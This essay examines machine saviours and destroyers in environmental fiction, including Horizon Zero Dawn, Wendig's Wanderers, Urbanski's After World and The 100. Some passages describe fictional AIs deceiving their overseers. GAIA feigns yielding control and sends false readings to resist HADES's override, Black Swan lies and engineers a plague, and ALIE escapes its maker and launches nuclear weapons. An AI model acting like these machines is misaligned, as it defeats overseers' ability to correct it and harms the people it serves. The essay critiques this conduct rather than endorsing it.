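Miyazaki's interviews support reading Nausicaä as a defender of life against planning. In Asahi Original's *At the shore of the Sea of Corruption* (1994), also available in a fan translation, he says that the people who made the forest could not have predicted what it would become, however many excellent ecologists they had. Someone who plants a camphor tree beside an office, he says, can't know whether two people will fall in love under it or whether it will fall on the building. He adds, "There can't be an ecosystem with a purpose." He means that the forest began with a purpose and outgrew it, and that an artificial forest can become a real one.

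The Ohmu, which Nausicaä loves more than she loves most people, are as artificial as the Crypt, and after the battle she notices that the Crypt's blood is the same as theirs. She can't object to the Crypt merely because people made it, so it is too crude to read her as siding with nature against machines.

Miyazaki told Yom that he gave up Marxism while trying to finish the manga, and with it historical materialism, the theory that economic forces drive history through a series of stages. The Crypt can be read as a central planner with a thousand-year plan, and the Dorok empire was collapsing in the manga when the Soviet Union fell, though Miyazaki doesn't make that comparison himself. He describes a more personal change, in which he stopped judging people by their class and started asking whether they were nice. He supported a campaign to protect a forest near Tokyo because he liked the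 people who ran it, and said he would pull out if "a fascist of ecology" took charge.

The other reading is that Nausicaä denies future people a cleansed world, and I think none of Miyazaki's remarks fully answers it.

Nausicaä may wrong two groups. The people in the eggs never get to live, though it is debatable whether she owes anything to people who don't exist yet. Her choice is harder to defend to the descendants of the crowd outside, because they will exist and she has destroyed the only known treatment for a condition that may kill them. She also consults nobody first and tells almost nobody afterwards, which are the same things she held against the Crypt.

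Her defenders can reply that nobody could have had the treatment without the Crypt. It shared knowledge only when doing so served its plan, so anyone who accepted its help would have remained under its control. They can also cite Miyazaki's camphor tree against the prediction that clean air will kill everyone. If nobody could foresee what the forest would become, nobody can be sure what human lungs will be like in another thousand years. But the same uncertainty counts equally against Nausicaä, who has staked people's survival on their ability to adapt.

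Gomi declines to say whether Nausicaä was right. The scholar Dani Cavallaro, quoted in Sabzian's *Kaze no tani no Naushika*, reads the manga's closing words, "no matter how difficult it is, we must live", as a frank admission that living will be hard, with no guarantee of peace. The first reading is clearly closer to what Miyazaki believed, and it gives Nausicaä a good reason to end the Crypt's rule but a much weaker one to destroy the eggs and the medicine too. She seems to know this, since she calls what she did a sin.

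### When nothing has gone wrong

BK-1 and the Crypt both plan to replace or remove the people they were supposed to help, but BK-1's story suggests how to prevent a second one. Azuma could have protected his laboratory from lightning, tested the androids before he gave them strong bodies, or written a better objective. These are all engineering fixes, and the happy robots at the end of *Casshan* suggest that someone eventually made them.

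None of this would have helped with the Crypt, because an inspector who compared its behaviour with its makers' intentions would have found it well aligned, with very little to correct. Miyazaki told Yom that machines are innocent and devoted, like a dog that obeys its master however evil the master is, and he thought the same idea lay behind Asimov's laws of robotics. He was talking about the God Warrior, but the description also suits the Crypt, which has stayed loyal for a thousand years to makers who are now dead.

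This is loss by transfer, except that the scientists gave away other people's power as well as their own. Sledge, who invented the humanoids in "With Folded Hands", locked himself out of his own machines and lived to regret it. The Crypt's makers locked out people who had not yet been born and who could not object to a plan they had never heard of. (GAIA, which restores a dead planet in the game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, also works for people who did not live to see the result.) Better engineering would only have made the plan harder to stop. The living needed an honest account of it and some way to refuse, and the Crypt's makers had provided neither. Nausicaä could refuse only because she happened to arrive with a weapon left over from the war that had destroyed the old world.

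## A runaway machine and a machine rescuer: Horizon Zero Dawn (2017)

In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, a video game released by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games in 2017, a group of scientists decides how people will live centuries later, as the makers of the Crypt did. The Crypt's makers told later generations nothing about the plan they were living in. The scientists in the game mean to leave a full explanation, but the businessman whose company paid for the project deletes it. The game also has two machines where the usual rescue story has one. A swarm of military robots gets out of control and kills everything on Earth, and then an artificial mind called GAIA brings life back, doing almost exactly what its makers wanted.

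Players learn this slowly and out of order. They control Aloy, a young hunter in the thirty-first century, when people live in tribes and machines shaped like animals roam the ruins. Aloy grew up as an outcast and wants to know who her mother was. She finds a device that reads old recordings and uses it to piece together the past from diaries, office files and holograms scattered across the American West.

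### Green robots, then weapons

Ted Faro founds Faro Automated Solutions in 2033 and succeeds with robot servants and bodyguards. In the 2040s, the roboticist Elisabet Sobeck designs a line of green robots for him. They clean the sea, soil and air and, according to Vera Campillay's *Imaginarios ecodistópicos para un postantropoceno* (2026), restore the Amazon. Faro's official biography, an in-game document reproduced in Horizon Wiki's *Bio*, calls this period the "Claw-back" and credits the robots with leading the race to solve the climate crisis. The robots stay under human control, and this technological fix for climate change works and makes Faro very rich.

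At the end of the decade, Faro opens a military branch, which dominates the world market by 2053. According to a recap on Giant Bomb, Sobeck leaves in disgust and founds her own firm to continue the environmental work. Faro files many lawsuits against it.

His best-selling weapons are the Chariot robots. They fight as a swarm, they can build more of themselves, they can turn living matter into fuel, and nobody can break their encryption. An army would want all of this because robots far from home can't count on deliveries of fuel or spare parts, and a weapon the enemy can switch off is worse than useless. (The inventors of the humanoids and of Colossus also made sure nobody could interfere with their machines, for similar reasons.) The fuel has some basis in reality. Megan Condis, in *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse* (2020), quotes a 2009 press release in which the makers of a real military robot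 promised the public that it would eat only "twigs, grass clippings and wood chips".

In 2064 a glitch causes an energy company's robot swarm to stop obeying orders. Faro's programmers can't fix the glitch because the encryption locks them out too, according to Horizon Wiki's *Old Ones*. The robots treat every living thing as fuel and use it to make more robots, so their numbers grow exponentially. Faro calls Sobeck, and it emerges that all life on Earth has about fifteen months left.

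General Herres, the head of the American armed forces, later tells the scientists that breaking the swarm's codes and shutting it down is possible but would take half a century. Humanity will be extinct within sixteen months, so no one would be alive to finish the work.

### A guardian with nobody to supervise it

Sobeck's answer is Project Zero Dawn, which doesn't try to save anyone alive at the time. Herres tells the public that it is a secret superweapon, and millions of civilians die holding back the robots while they wait for it. The lie gives the scientists time. Recruits to the project learn the truth when they arrive, and those who refuse to work can choose between detention and euthanasia. *Lies for the "Greater Good"* (Austin, 2019) began the literature on Herres's lie.

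Herres also explains why a bunker or a space station wouldn't help. Survivors would come back only to a poisonous rock covered with millions of robots, hibernating until something edible appears, so any plan has to begin after everyone is dead.

That requirement determines most of GAIA's design. The system has to wait decades for the codes, then repair the atmosphere and ocean over several centuries, with no engineers to fix mistakes. A fixed list of instructions would fail at the first unexpected event, so Sobeck wants a conscious machine that can make trillions of decisions for itself. Her team also has no time to build the equipment, so it builds only the core of the system, stores the seeds and embryos, and leaves GAIA to invent and manufacture each robot when it needs one.

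A machine with this much freedom needs some reason to use it well. The governments in the carbon dioxide example gave their machine a number, but Sobeck does something closer to bringing up a child. She tells GAIA stories and gives it emotion and empathy, which the law of the time forbids, according to the fan guide *GAIA*. TV Tropes' *Quotes / Horizon Zero Dawn* transcribes a conversation in which Sobeck remembers setting fire to a pine tree with a homemade electrical gadget as a girl. Her mother showed her the dead baby birds and told her that being smart counts for nothing unless she uses it "to serve life, not death". GAIA asks what Sobeck felt, what her mother said and, later, what she would have wished for a child of her own.

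GAIA has nine subordinate functions. In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), it sends Aloy a list of them, which Horizon Wiki's *The Subordinate Functions* reproduces. MINERVA works out the swarm's shutdown codes and broadcasts them. HEPHAESTUS, by far the largest, designs and builds the machines. AETHER cleans the air, POSEIDON cleans the water, DEMETER restores the soil and plants, and ARTEMIS brings back the animals. ELEUTHIA grows human beings from frozen embryos in underground nurseries called Cradles, and APOLLO is supposed to educate these people. HADES, the smallest, destroys biospheres that have failed.

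### Why GAIA needed HADES

Sobeck doubted that GAIA would succeed on the first attempt. Suppose the new plants take root, but the air is changing in a way that will kill them within a century. GAIA should clear them away and try a different mixture before it runs out of seeds. HADES, built for this case, takes command, runs the terraforming in reverse until the planet is bare, and then lets GAIA start again.

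It may seem odd that GAIA can't do this itself. The reason is in a work log by Travis Tate, the programmer in charge of HADES, which Horizon Wiki's *HADES Protocol* reproduces. In Tate's simulations GAIA refused to let go. If his takeover code was too gentle, GAIA pretended to give up control, then quietly undid everything HADES was doing and sent back false readings to hide it. If the code was too rough, HADES got control but damaged GAIA so badly that it couldn't take over again afterwards. Tate finally found a way to seal GAIA inside a protective shell, unharmed, while HADES took its place. (He wrote this down after taking three sleeping pills, and the log ends with the word "alligators".)

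Tate finds GAIA's behaviour endearing, but it should worry him more than it does. GAIA is the best-intentioned machine in the story, and its good intentions lead it to deceive its makers whenever they try to overrule it. It resists for the same reason as the machine ordered to lower carbon dioxide, except that its goal is to protect living things. Sobeck taught it that goal so well that nobody could trust it to admit defeat.

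### How HADES got loose

GAIA restores the planet, and people live on it for centuries. Then, in August 3020, a signal from an unknown sender reaches GAIA's headquarters. Horizon Wiki's *Extinction Signal* uses messages and dialogue from both games to piece together what happens next. The signal turns the subordinate functions into independent minds, and HADES tries to take control and reverse the terraforming. GAIA can't hold it off, so it overloads its reactor to destroy them both. But HADES releases a virus that dissolves the code tying all the functions to GAIA, and they escape before the explosion.

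As its last act, GAIA orders a Cradle to grow a clone of Sobeck. The clone, Aloy, has no mother in the ordinary sense, and her genes will unlock the old laboratories.

HADES ends up inside a derelict war machine, without access to the equipment it was meant to use. It persuades a cult that it is a god and sends the cultists to capture a tower it can use to wake Faro's swarm. HEPHAESTUS, which now controls the factories, concludes that humans threaten its machines and the biosphere, and starts building machines to kill people.

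Published summaries get HADES wrong in several ways. *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West*, Frank Bosman and Archibald van Wieringen's entry in CDAMM, a dictionary of apocalyptic movements, describes HADES as destroying every world GAIA made, successful or not, until GAIA's self-destruction let the last one survive. In the game, HADES goes rogue only after GAIA has succeeded. Vera Campillay writes that HADES was designed to reactivate Faro's robots, but it improvised this after losing the proper tools.

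Ian Faith's *Technology Worship, Media Archaeology, and Zombie Media in Horizon Zero Dawn* argues that HADES is hard to call evil because it does exactly what its programmers told it to do. This is only partly right. GAIA's list gives its task as the "destruction of non-viable biospheres", but in 3020 the biosphere was viable, so HADES was carrying out the action while ignoring the condition that was supposed to trigger it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Horizon Zero Dawn* also points out that GAIA is no longer there to take back control, and HADES was only safe when its control was temporary.

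HADES has the weakness that Wiener saw in all failsafes. Sobeck's team recognised one danger, that GAIA might cling to a failed world, so Tate made sure GAIA couldn't resist HADES. Nobody seems to have asked what would happen if HADES itself went wrong. Tate's success may well be why GAIA had no better defence than blowing itself up.

In *Forbidden West*, the signal turns out to have come from Nemesis, an artificial mind created by Far Zenith, a group of billionaires who had escaped the swarm by spaceship and settled near the star Sirius. Nemesis turned on them. It expected them to flee back to Earth, so it sent the signal to make HADES wipe out life there. The other functions woke up by accident. In *Casshan*, lightning also gives a useful machine a dangerous mind, but Guerrilla's version makes better sense, because an attacker who wants a planet dead would naturally look for a device already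 built for the purpose.

Aloy also finds a surviving backup of GAIA, restarts it, and wipes out what remains of HADES. The sequel presents this as good news, but anyone who remembers Tate's simulations may be less comfortable, because the new GAIA has no built-in system to overrule it.

### The lost archive

Aloy's people know none of this because Faro deleted every copy of APOLLO in February, 1,000 years before they were born. APOLLO held humanity's knowledge and culture, and it was supposed to teach the first new children what had happened to the old world so that they wouldn't repeat it. By then the swarm had nearly finished, and Sobeck was dead. She had gone outside to close a faulty seal that would have given away the position of GAIA's headquarters. Faro appeared to the other project leaders as a hologram and told them what he had just done. He couldn't bear the thought of innocent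 people inheriting what he called a disease. Samina Ebadji, who ran APOLLO, reminded him that it had more than three thousand failsafe conditions. He then killed them all by letting the air out of the room.

Faro's motives are probably mixed. The APOLLO archive would have taught every future child that his robots ended the world, and he never mentions that. But his argument still deserves an answer, and Guerrilla's is that people can be cruel without the archive. The innocents grow up without history, science or any memory of capitalism, yet one of their kings has his neighbours and his own subjects killed in ritual sacrifices, according to PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*.

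Losing the archive also changes what kind of rescue this is. Nausicaä's best complaint against the Crypt was that it hid its purpose from the people whose lives it had arranged. Sobeck's plan met that complaint in advance, at least on paper. Without APOLLO, Aloy's tribe ends up worshipping the door of a Cradle as its goddess, and people depend on machines that keep their air and soil healthy without knowing that they do. (In *Forbidden West* a copy of APOLLO turns up on Far Zenith's ship.)

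### Growth, care and combat

Many critics take the game to be about capitalism. Art and Climate Change's video essay *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2021) compares the swarm to capital in Marx's sense, which has to keep growing, feeds on living labour as the robots feed on living matter, and changes too quickly for governments to regulate. In this reading, the sixteen months stand for the short time left to cut emissions. The comparison suits the swarm well, but the video essay also applies it to HADES, where it fails because HADES's goal isn't to accumulate anything.

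Condis argues more carefully that the green robots were a technofix that relieved symptoms without addressing their cause, an economy in which every invention has to make a profit. She thinks the game makes the robots' conversion into weapons look inevitable. "Inevitable" is a little strong, since Sobeck went on building green robots at her own firm. But Faro could sue that firm with money he had made from her earlier robots, which rather supports Condis's general point.

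In *Ecofeminism and Gaia Theory in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018), Woolbright argues that Aloy is an ecofeminist heroine. Ecofeminists hold that the domination of nature and the domination of women are connected, and Woolbright finds both gender progress and ecological thinking in Aloy. Much in the plot supports this reading. Sobeck's mother teaches her to care for living things, Sobeck teaches GAIA, and GAIA creates Aloy, while a man sells the weapons and destroys the library. GAIA is also named after James Lovelock's theory of the Earth. A sceptic could reply that Sobeck's description of GAIA as "Mother Nature as an AI" repeats the very old idea that women exist to be mothers.

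Condis mainly argues that playing the game works against all this. Climate change is an example of what the critic Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm that spreads gradually and out of sight, so hardly anyone recognises it as violence. An action game needs enemies to shoot, so Guerrilla moved the slow disaster into the background and put killer robots in front, which is why Condis calls it the wrong apocalypse. She remembers listening to a recording of a doomed scientist when a group of enemies attacked and drowned it out.

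Andrei Nae, whom Bosman and van Wieringen quote, goes further and says the game runs on "the very principles that the game's narrative claims to reject". Players gather resources, turn them into better weapons and use those to gather more. Nae also observes that nature in the game is a resource that always grows back, in a passage quoted in *Virtual Post-apocalypses between Flame-hair Saviours and Useless Heroes* (Favaro, 2026).

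The plot makes this worse than either critic says. Many of the machines that Aloy hunts for parts belong to the system GAIA built to maintain the biosphere, so the player spends dozens of hours damaging that system. HEPHAESTUS builds machines to fight back because it has noticed the damage. Its conclusion that humans threaten the biosphere has some basis, but the player never sees the air get worse, because new machines keep appearing.

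As an alternative, Condis recommends *Heaven's Vault* (2019), in which an archaeologist translates ancient inscriptions and gradually discovers that a buried starship is draining the water and air from a group of inhabited moons. *Horizon* already has some of this kind of discovery. Faith describes Aloy as an archaeologist of old media, and players find Tate's log, Faro's biography and Herres's lie by searching patiently, without having to fight. Condis is right that players can skip most of this material, and for those who do, the story is about shooting robot dinosaurs.

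### One bad owner and one good engineer

A simpler complaint about the game's politics is that Guerrilla blames the end of the world on one reckless rich man and then asks everyone to trust one brilliant woman. Favaro comes close to this when he writes that the choices of a few ultra-wealthy people condemn the world, and that the player learns that disaster can still be overcome "by the right individual". He draws on the critic Clint Jones, who worries that stories like this make the apocalypse attractive by promising a fresh start. A reviewer's article for GamesRadar+, *In this time of new beginnings*, gives some evidence for this worry by describing how the game had made the end of the world "kind of okay".

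The complaint is too hard on the game's account of the disaster. Faro didn't force anyone to buy his robots. According to Vera Campillay, most countries had them, and the first swarm to rebel belonged to an energy company. These customers all accepted self-replicating weapons they had no way to stop, and when things went wrong, the affected companies' first response was to sue. Sobeck isn't innocent either, since Faro developed the weapons from her designs. Players who read the game's documents will find a whole society of what Wiener called gadget worshipers, even if Faro gets most of the hatred.

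The game is much fairer about the rescue. Sobeck builds checks on her own work, including HADES, which exists because she expected to fail. But every check stays inside the project, which lies to the people outside and makes recruits choose between work, a cell and death. With sixteen months left, that may have been the only way, but Guerrilla never really tests her approach, because nothing that goes wrong in the story is her fault. When HADES, which she asked for, nearly ends the world a second time, Guerrilla blames the signal. The title of Blizzard Watch's *Horizon’s Dr. Elisabet Sobeck, designer of Zero Dawn and savior of humanity* (2022) sums up how players are supposed to feel about her.

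The story also supports a different conclusion, that the controls were badly designed. The swarm destroyed the world because nobody could override it. Faro was able to erase APOLLO because he held an "Omega clearance" that overrode everything, and at least one of the project's own leaders had never heard of it. A more decent man in Faro's place would have prevented both disasters, but so would ordinary rules, such as a shutdown code that several governments hold jointly and an archive that no single person can erase. The game doesn't consider such rules. A thousand years later, the laboratories that could save the planet still open for only one person, so everyone depends on her being decent.

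## Machines that answer by removing people: Wanderers (2019) and After World (2023)

Nobody intended Faro's robots to kill everyone; they did so because they ran on living matter. In two American novels, Chuck Wendig's *Wanderers* and Debbie Urbanski's *After World*, a machine examines what people are doing to the environment and concludes that there should be far fewer of them, or none. Thomas Grey's computer reached much the same conclusion in 1972, but it could only advise. Wendig doesn't reveal his machine's conclusion until the end of a nearly 800-page book. The publisher's blurb for *After World* reveals its machine's conclusion in the first two sentences.

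### The sleepwalkers

Early in *Wanderers*, a teenager named Shana finds her younger sister, Nessie, walking away from home in a trance. Nobody can wake her. Other sleepwalkers join her on the road until there are hundreds. Needles can't pierce their skin, and when a policeman tries to restrain one sleepwalker, the sleepwalker convulses and explodes. People call the sleepwalkers the flock, and they call the relatives and hangers-on who travel with them the shepherds.

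Benji Ray is an epidemiologist who used to work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. When nobody would believe that a disease was spreading, he invented figures about it and lost his job. Black Swan, an AI for predicting outbreaks, asks for him by name. He doesn't know at first that Black Swan also thinks a lie is acceptable if it gets people to deal with a disaster.

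Benji mistakes the sleepwalking for the outbreak, which starts elsewhere, when bats attack a theme-park owner at a building site. The owner gradually loses his mind and dies covered in fungus. The disease, White Mask, destroys the brain and spreads very easily.

According to the Brodacious Book Club podcast's plot summary, Sadie, the programmer who looks after Black Swan, confesses to Benji about halfway through the book that the AI received a message from its own future self, warning that White Mask would cause a mass extinction. Black Swan therefore put microscopic robots into selected people to protect them. These people are the sleepwalkers, who were never ill. Black Swan is walking them to Ouray, a small town in Colorado, where they can sleep until the danger has passed.

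The last few pages overturn this explanation too. The robots take over Shana on the road. When she wakes in Ouray five years later, she discovers that Black Swan lied about the future and started the epidemic itself. Recaptains' *Wanderers by Chuck Wendig* (2020) says Black Swan engineered the outbreak to save the planet. TV Tropes' *Wanderers*, a fan page, adds that Black Swan blackmailed an employee of a bioweapons laboratory into releasing the fungus.

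Wendig hides the premise well by giving puzzled readers a false answer just when they want one. One of the podcast's hosts spent much of the book annoyed that the time travel made no sense, since if Black Swan could send messages to the past, it could have prevented the disease. She decided at the end that Wendig had misled her on purpose and that the plot hole was a clue. Wendig also disguises the role of climate change early on. The characters first believe another lie, that a warming world let the fungus out.

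The novel contains other hints. In the opening scene, a woman in Japan who has discovered a comet suddenly starts to believe that the world has too many people, and she dies soon afterwards. Lisle Library's *Our Discussion of Wanderers by Chuck Wendig* reports that a member of a reading group decoded a binary chapter heading as "Maybe we deserve it". The same group complained that bringing in climate change at the end added "yet another trope". Climate change does come in late, when almost nobody is left alive.

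### Black Swan's case

The summaries give Black Swan two motives. According to Recaptains, it wanted to save the planet. According to TV Tropes, the AI foresaw that environmental collapse would make human beings extinct, and killed most of them so that a few could survive. The flock makes the second motive more likely, because a machine that cared only about the planet would have had no reason to keep anyone alive. Asimov's Machines reasoned similarly when they harmed a few opponents for the good of humanity, though those people only lost their jobs.

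On this reading, the argument is simple. If warming is going to kill everyone, a plague that kills nearly everyone now is an improvement, provided that the survivors get a planet they can live on. The argument depends completely on the forecast, and the only evidence for the forecast is Black Swan's word. It had also predicted that White Mask would be an extinction event, but about 1 percent of people turn out never to develop symptoms, which would be nearly 80 million worldwide. Either Black Swan got this badly wrong or it was lying again, and neither is a good reason to trust it about the climate, which is much harder to predict than an epidemic it had designed. (The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports describe very serious damage, doesn't forecast human extinction.)

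Black Swan also seems to have skipped every milder option. It could fool the CDC, control hundreds of bodies at once and, if TV Tropes is right, blackmail people into mass murder, so it could have tried blackmailing oil executives first.

Black Swan's choice of survivors is no more reassuring. Benji finds that the sleepwalkers are unusually healthy and intelligent, and that they include no very young children or old people. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' interview *What’s Science Fiction is Prologue* (2023), Wendig calls them a "brain trust" that the AI handpicked, with the skills to get old technology working again. But Nessie is there at least partly because her mother took part in Black Swan's original experiment and posted her a test tube, so the AI does not select people for the new world on merit alone.

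In the Bible, God both tells Noah to build an ark and sends the flood. Wendig's survivors seem to notice the resemblance, since many of them start a church and worship Black Swan. Black Swan tells Shana, who is pregnant, that they will worship her and her child too. She says nothing about what Black Swan did because she is afraid the worshippers would hate them both.

This is loss by seizure, but Black Swan needed a lot of human help. The shepherds guarded the flock across America, and some of them died fighting off a white supremacist militia that thought the sleepwalkers were evil. They would probably not have done this if they had known that Black Swan created the plague. The podcast's hosts were dismayed to find themselves wondering whether the militia had been right. The militia was wrong, because it knew nothing about Black Swan's plan and killed sleepwalkers who had never agreed to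 take part in one. But readers are bound to feel uncomfortable when they learn what the plan was, because Wendig has made them cheer for it for several hundred pages.

### What Wayward adds

In the sequel, *Wayward* (2022), Benji learns the truth about the disease, and Black Swan has a new plan to fix what went wrong with the old one, which requires Shana's child. According to the Kirkus review of *Wayward*, Black Swan kidnaps the boy, and Shana and Benji cross the country to the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta to get him back. Ed Creel, a bigoted president who has spent years in a luxury bunker, is also heading there with an army.

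Black Swan keeps intervening in human life after its first monstrous emergency measure, and nobody in Ouray ever gave it a task that could count as finished. Wendig (2023), in *Out This Week*, writes that it "has grown strange in its proximity to humanity" and that its designs for people get darker every day.

Brown (2022), in *A Cathartic SF Thriller*, blames Black Swan's makers. In Brown's view, an AI is what people put into it, and the people who built this one were arrogant and careless, in a society that also produces men like Creel. Brown concludes that "Black Swan is us". That is a reasonable warning to programmers, but only a few scientists built Black Swan, and "us" also includes the billions who had no say in it and died. BK-1, the pollution robot in *Casshan*, similarly blamed human beings in general.

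Wendig's remarks suggest a better answer to Black Swan. He told the Union of Concerned Scientists that he wrote the sequel, *Wayward*, partly against the fantasy of surviving in a bunker with one's family, because people usually come together in a crisis. If he is right, Black Swan was wrong to assume that the people it killed would never have cooperated in time to save themselves. The survivors spend the sequel cooperating. Publishers Weekly found that heavy-handed political satire drowned out the book's more thoughtful parts, and Creel does take up a lot of space that Wendig could have given to this argument.

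### A proposal that nobody adopted

In *After World*, humanity asks an AI for a solution to accelerating environmental collapse, and it proposes removing humans from the ecosystem. In a review also titled *After World*, Coates says that people "ostensibly" reject this, and quotes the novel on how safe they felt: "No one and nothing would ever trigger human extinction to save the planet".

Then somebody or something releases a virus called S., which makes every person on Earth infertile. On the podcast Imaginize.World, Urbanski refers to "whoever and or whatever is organizing the Great Transition", the novel's name for the period between the news that humans will die out and the planet's recovery without them. An official rejection has very little effect if the machine can act anyway, or if enough people privately agree with it.

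Many people soon accept their extinction, or at least behave as if they did. Doctorow, in *Cory Doctorow Reviews*, describes a manic insistence that extinction is good news and long overdue. After the takeover, people quickly begin to help administer their own removal. The government hands out suicide pills for when food runs out, and the public honours people who die early as heroes. In Doctorow's view, humanity is telling itself that a chaotic and desperate end is a noble choice.

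The bureaucracy also promises an afterlife through the Digital Human Archive Project, which records everyone with cameras, microphones and body sensors, turns each life into a story and uploads it to a virtual world called Maia. When the novel opens, the project has archived 12,000,203,891 people and only one is left.

### Sen's notebooks

Sen Anon is eighteen and lives alone in a dead man's cabin in upstate New York, where her two mothers left her. She works as a witness for the Department of Transition, walking in the woods and writing down how nature is coming back. In an extract that Urbanski published before the novel came out, the narrator says Sen is to carry on for another 1,396 days, until the harm she does by eating and breathing outweighs the value of her notes.

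One listed benefit of Sen's work is "proof that humans participated willingly in the Great Transition", but nobody asked her whether she was willing. The witnessing manual forbids vulgarity, repetition and negativity, which makes it difficult to record an objection, and her entry for that day consists mostly of one swear word. She can't eat a rotting animal that she finds in a pond, because it is illegal to put her own survival above an animal's.

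Animals also do poorly under these rules. After the announcement of the virus, a guard at the city zoo released all the animals, so there are elephants in Sen's woods. Most of the freed animals will be dead by spring because they depended on their keepers. The narrator remarks, in its usual flat tone, that sacrifices are sometimes necessary for a larger goal.

Sen tries to talk to someone on the witnesses' network, but no interview partners are online. The estimated wait is 302 minutes, and about an hour later it is 427. She gives up and talks to herself about her mother Lindsy, a scientist who used to wake her and ask whether she had dreamed about animals. Lindsy had come to believe that as long as her daughter dreamed about them, they couldn't all disappear. When Sen stopped dreaming about animals, she looked up extinct ones in Lindsy's books and pretended she had dreamed about them.

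### A narrator who arrived late

The narrator is an AI called storyworker ad39-393a-7fbc, whose job is to turn Sen's data into a novel for the archive. It ranks below Emily, the AI in charge of the archive, and Emily ranks below a larger AI that Urbanski mostly leaves unnamed. The storyworker has read many twenty-first-century novels and copies their habits, including short chapters, which it justifies with a study of why readers give up on books. Its specification lists empathy and insubordination among the errors that could be fatal, and it develops both. It grows attached to Sen, dislikes where her story is going and starts to resist its training in the hope of saving her.

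In the interview *Debbie Urbanski*, Knych asked why the AI narrator of *After World* falls in love. Urbanski answered that it was trained on novels, which are full of love, and that it studies Sen very closely. She thinks that people come to love what they study. During the pandemic she photographed dandelions and ants with her phone and found herself caring about both.

This answers the big AI better than any speech in defence of humanity would have. The big AI can easily reduce the population because it treats twelve billion people as a quantity, but the storyworker deals with one girl who cries at night and doesn't know the names of plants, and it can't bear to finish the job. Its love isn't altogether comforting, because Sen never agreed to let it know her pulse or watch her burn her mother's farewell letter. Urbanski says it is debatable whether this love is what Sen wanted.

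Urbanski added the storyworker late. She got the idea for the book in the mid-2010s, when she was reading about species extinction and came across a scientist's calm remark that humans would die out like every other species. Her first version had no narrator. It was a box of documents, out of order, that somebody or something had found after everyone was gone. Her agent thought this would be hard to sell and suggested a narrator. Since no humans were left to tell the story, they settled on an AI in about 2019. A later editor had her take the AI out, but she put it back for the version Simon & Schuster published. The company moved publication up to December 2023 because AI and climate disasters were both in the news.

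Readers who take *After World* as a warning about AI are focusing on the part that came last. In *The Big Idea*, Urbanski describes the AI as a framework for "my nature book". She wanted a story that didn't have people at its centre. In *After World* the world awakens when cities turn into forest, whereas in Emily St. John Mandel's *Station Eleven* (2014), which Sen reads in the cabin, it awakens when survivors get newspapers and electric light back. An earlier literary agent asked for a few humans floating in space at the end, as a note of hope, but Urbanski refused because she thought they would only repeat their mistakes somewhere else.

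### ALIE in The 100

The AI in the television series *The 100* (2014–2020) reaches the same answer with much less hesitation. A scientist named Becca creates ALIE to make life better for humanity. ALIE decides that the basic problem is too many people, escapes Becca's control and launches the world's nuclear missiles. Almost a century later, it is recruiting the survivors' descendants into the City of Light, a virtual city without pain. They enter by swallowing a small chip, which also lets ALIE control their bodies.

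ALIE has one good argument. Nuclear power stations that survived the war are melting down because ALIE's solution to overpopulation left nobody to look after them. Within months most of the Earth will be uninhabitable, so the City of Light may be the only refuge. The heroine, Clarke, switches ALIE off anyway because she thinks people should face the danger and try to overcome it.

All three machines keep people in a simulation. The flock sleeps for years in a virtual copy of Ouray, *After World* has Maia, and ALIE has its city. Perhaps the writers wanted somewhere to put the dead and the sleeping, but a simulation also makes removing people look less serious, because a machine can claim that nobody has really gone. Urbanski lets the reader decide whether an uploaded story is a person. A summary of Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity* on the Lifeboat Foundation's website describes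 one group of thinkers who feel that humanity may deserve extinction and another who want technology to carry us beyond the human body. The two groups seem to have little in common, but the authorities in *After World* offer both programmes together.

### From "people cause the damage" to "remove people"

It is easy to accept that people are causing the damage and to feel that the machine's answer, though horrible, follows logically. It doesn't follow without several more premises:

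1. People are causing the damage.
2. They will go on causing it for as long as they exist.
3. The damage will heal once they are gone.
4. A healed planet without people is worth more than the people.
5. Anyone who sees this may act on it without their consent.

The first premise is true but loosely worded. Oxfam and the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2020 that the richest tenth of humanity caused about half of all carbon emissions between 1990 and 2015, and the poorest half only about 7 percent. The word "people" groups them all together, which is already a value judgement. When Sen was a child, Lindsy asked her whether she or a plague of snails could do more harm to the world. Lindsy laughed when Sen said that she wasn't destroying anything, but Sen had the better argument.

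The claim that people can't stop confuses existing with living in a particular way. Urbanski drew this distinction when her Imaginize.World interviewer spoke of preserving "humanity and its way of life", replying that she wished those two things were more separate. A society can close its coal mines and still have children. It may never choose to close them, but that is a guess about politics, and a machine able to impose extinction on the whole world could presumably impose a carbon tax instead.

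Without people, the planet would heal unevenly. Forests and fish would recover, quickly in many places, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that temperatures would remain high for centuries after the last person died. There would also be no one to shut down reactors properly or breed rare frogs in tanks. Delight Springs (2026), a blog, asks whether dying out would be an "awful abrogation of responsibility", since those who made the mess ought to stay and clean it up.

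The moral case depends mostly on the fourth premise. In 1973 the Australian philosopher Richard Sylvan imagined the last man on Earth destroying every other living thing before he dies. Most people feel that this would be wrong, even though no human would be left to mind. Sylvan concluded that nature matters in its own right and called the opposite view "human chauvinism", a phrase that The Ethics Centre's *The last man on earth* explains. Glannon, writing for the medical journal *BMJ*'s blogs, takes nearly the opposite position, that a world without us would be "good or bad for no one". That would mean the machine in *After World* achieves nothing for anybody, but it probably isn't quite right, because an elephant can have a good or a bad life without a human watching. Sylvan's argument gives the machine little support either, because it shows that a forest has some value of its own, not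 that the forest is worth more than Sen and twelve billion others.

Some philosophers take the comparison seriously. In a Literary Hub essay introducing the book *Should We Go Extinct?*, Todd May argues that human practices such as factory farming and deforestation cause animals so much misery that it might be better if people stopped having children. May stresses the "might", since people also create art and science and can do a good deal to justify their continued existence. But May is addressing readers who remain free to have children. Even if May is right that extinction would be better, justifying a virus also requires the fifth premise, which May's essay does not supply.

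Sterilisation is easier to defend than a plague, because it doesn't kill anyone. Do the Math's *8 billion will die* (2025) answers the charge that a plan for humanity's future would condemn eight billion people to death by pointing out that they will all die anyway. That is true, but it doesn't justify Black Swan's plague, since murder victims would also have died eventually. It works a little better as a defence of sterilisation. But sterilisation takes away something most people want very badly, and it leaves an ageing population with nobody to grow its food. In Urbanski's novel, that leads to the suicide pills within months.

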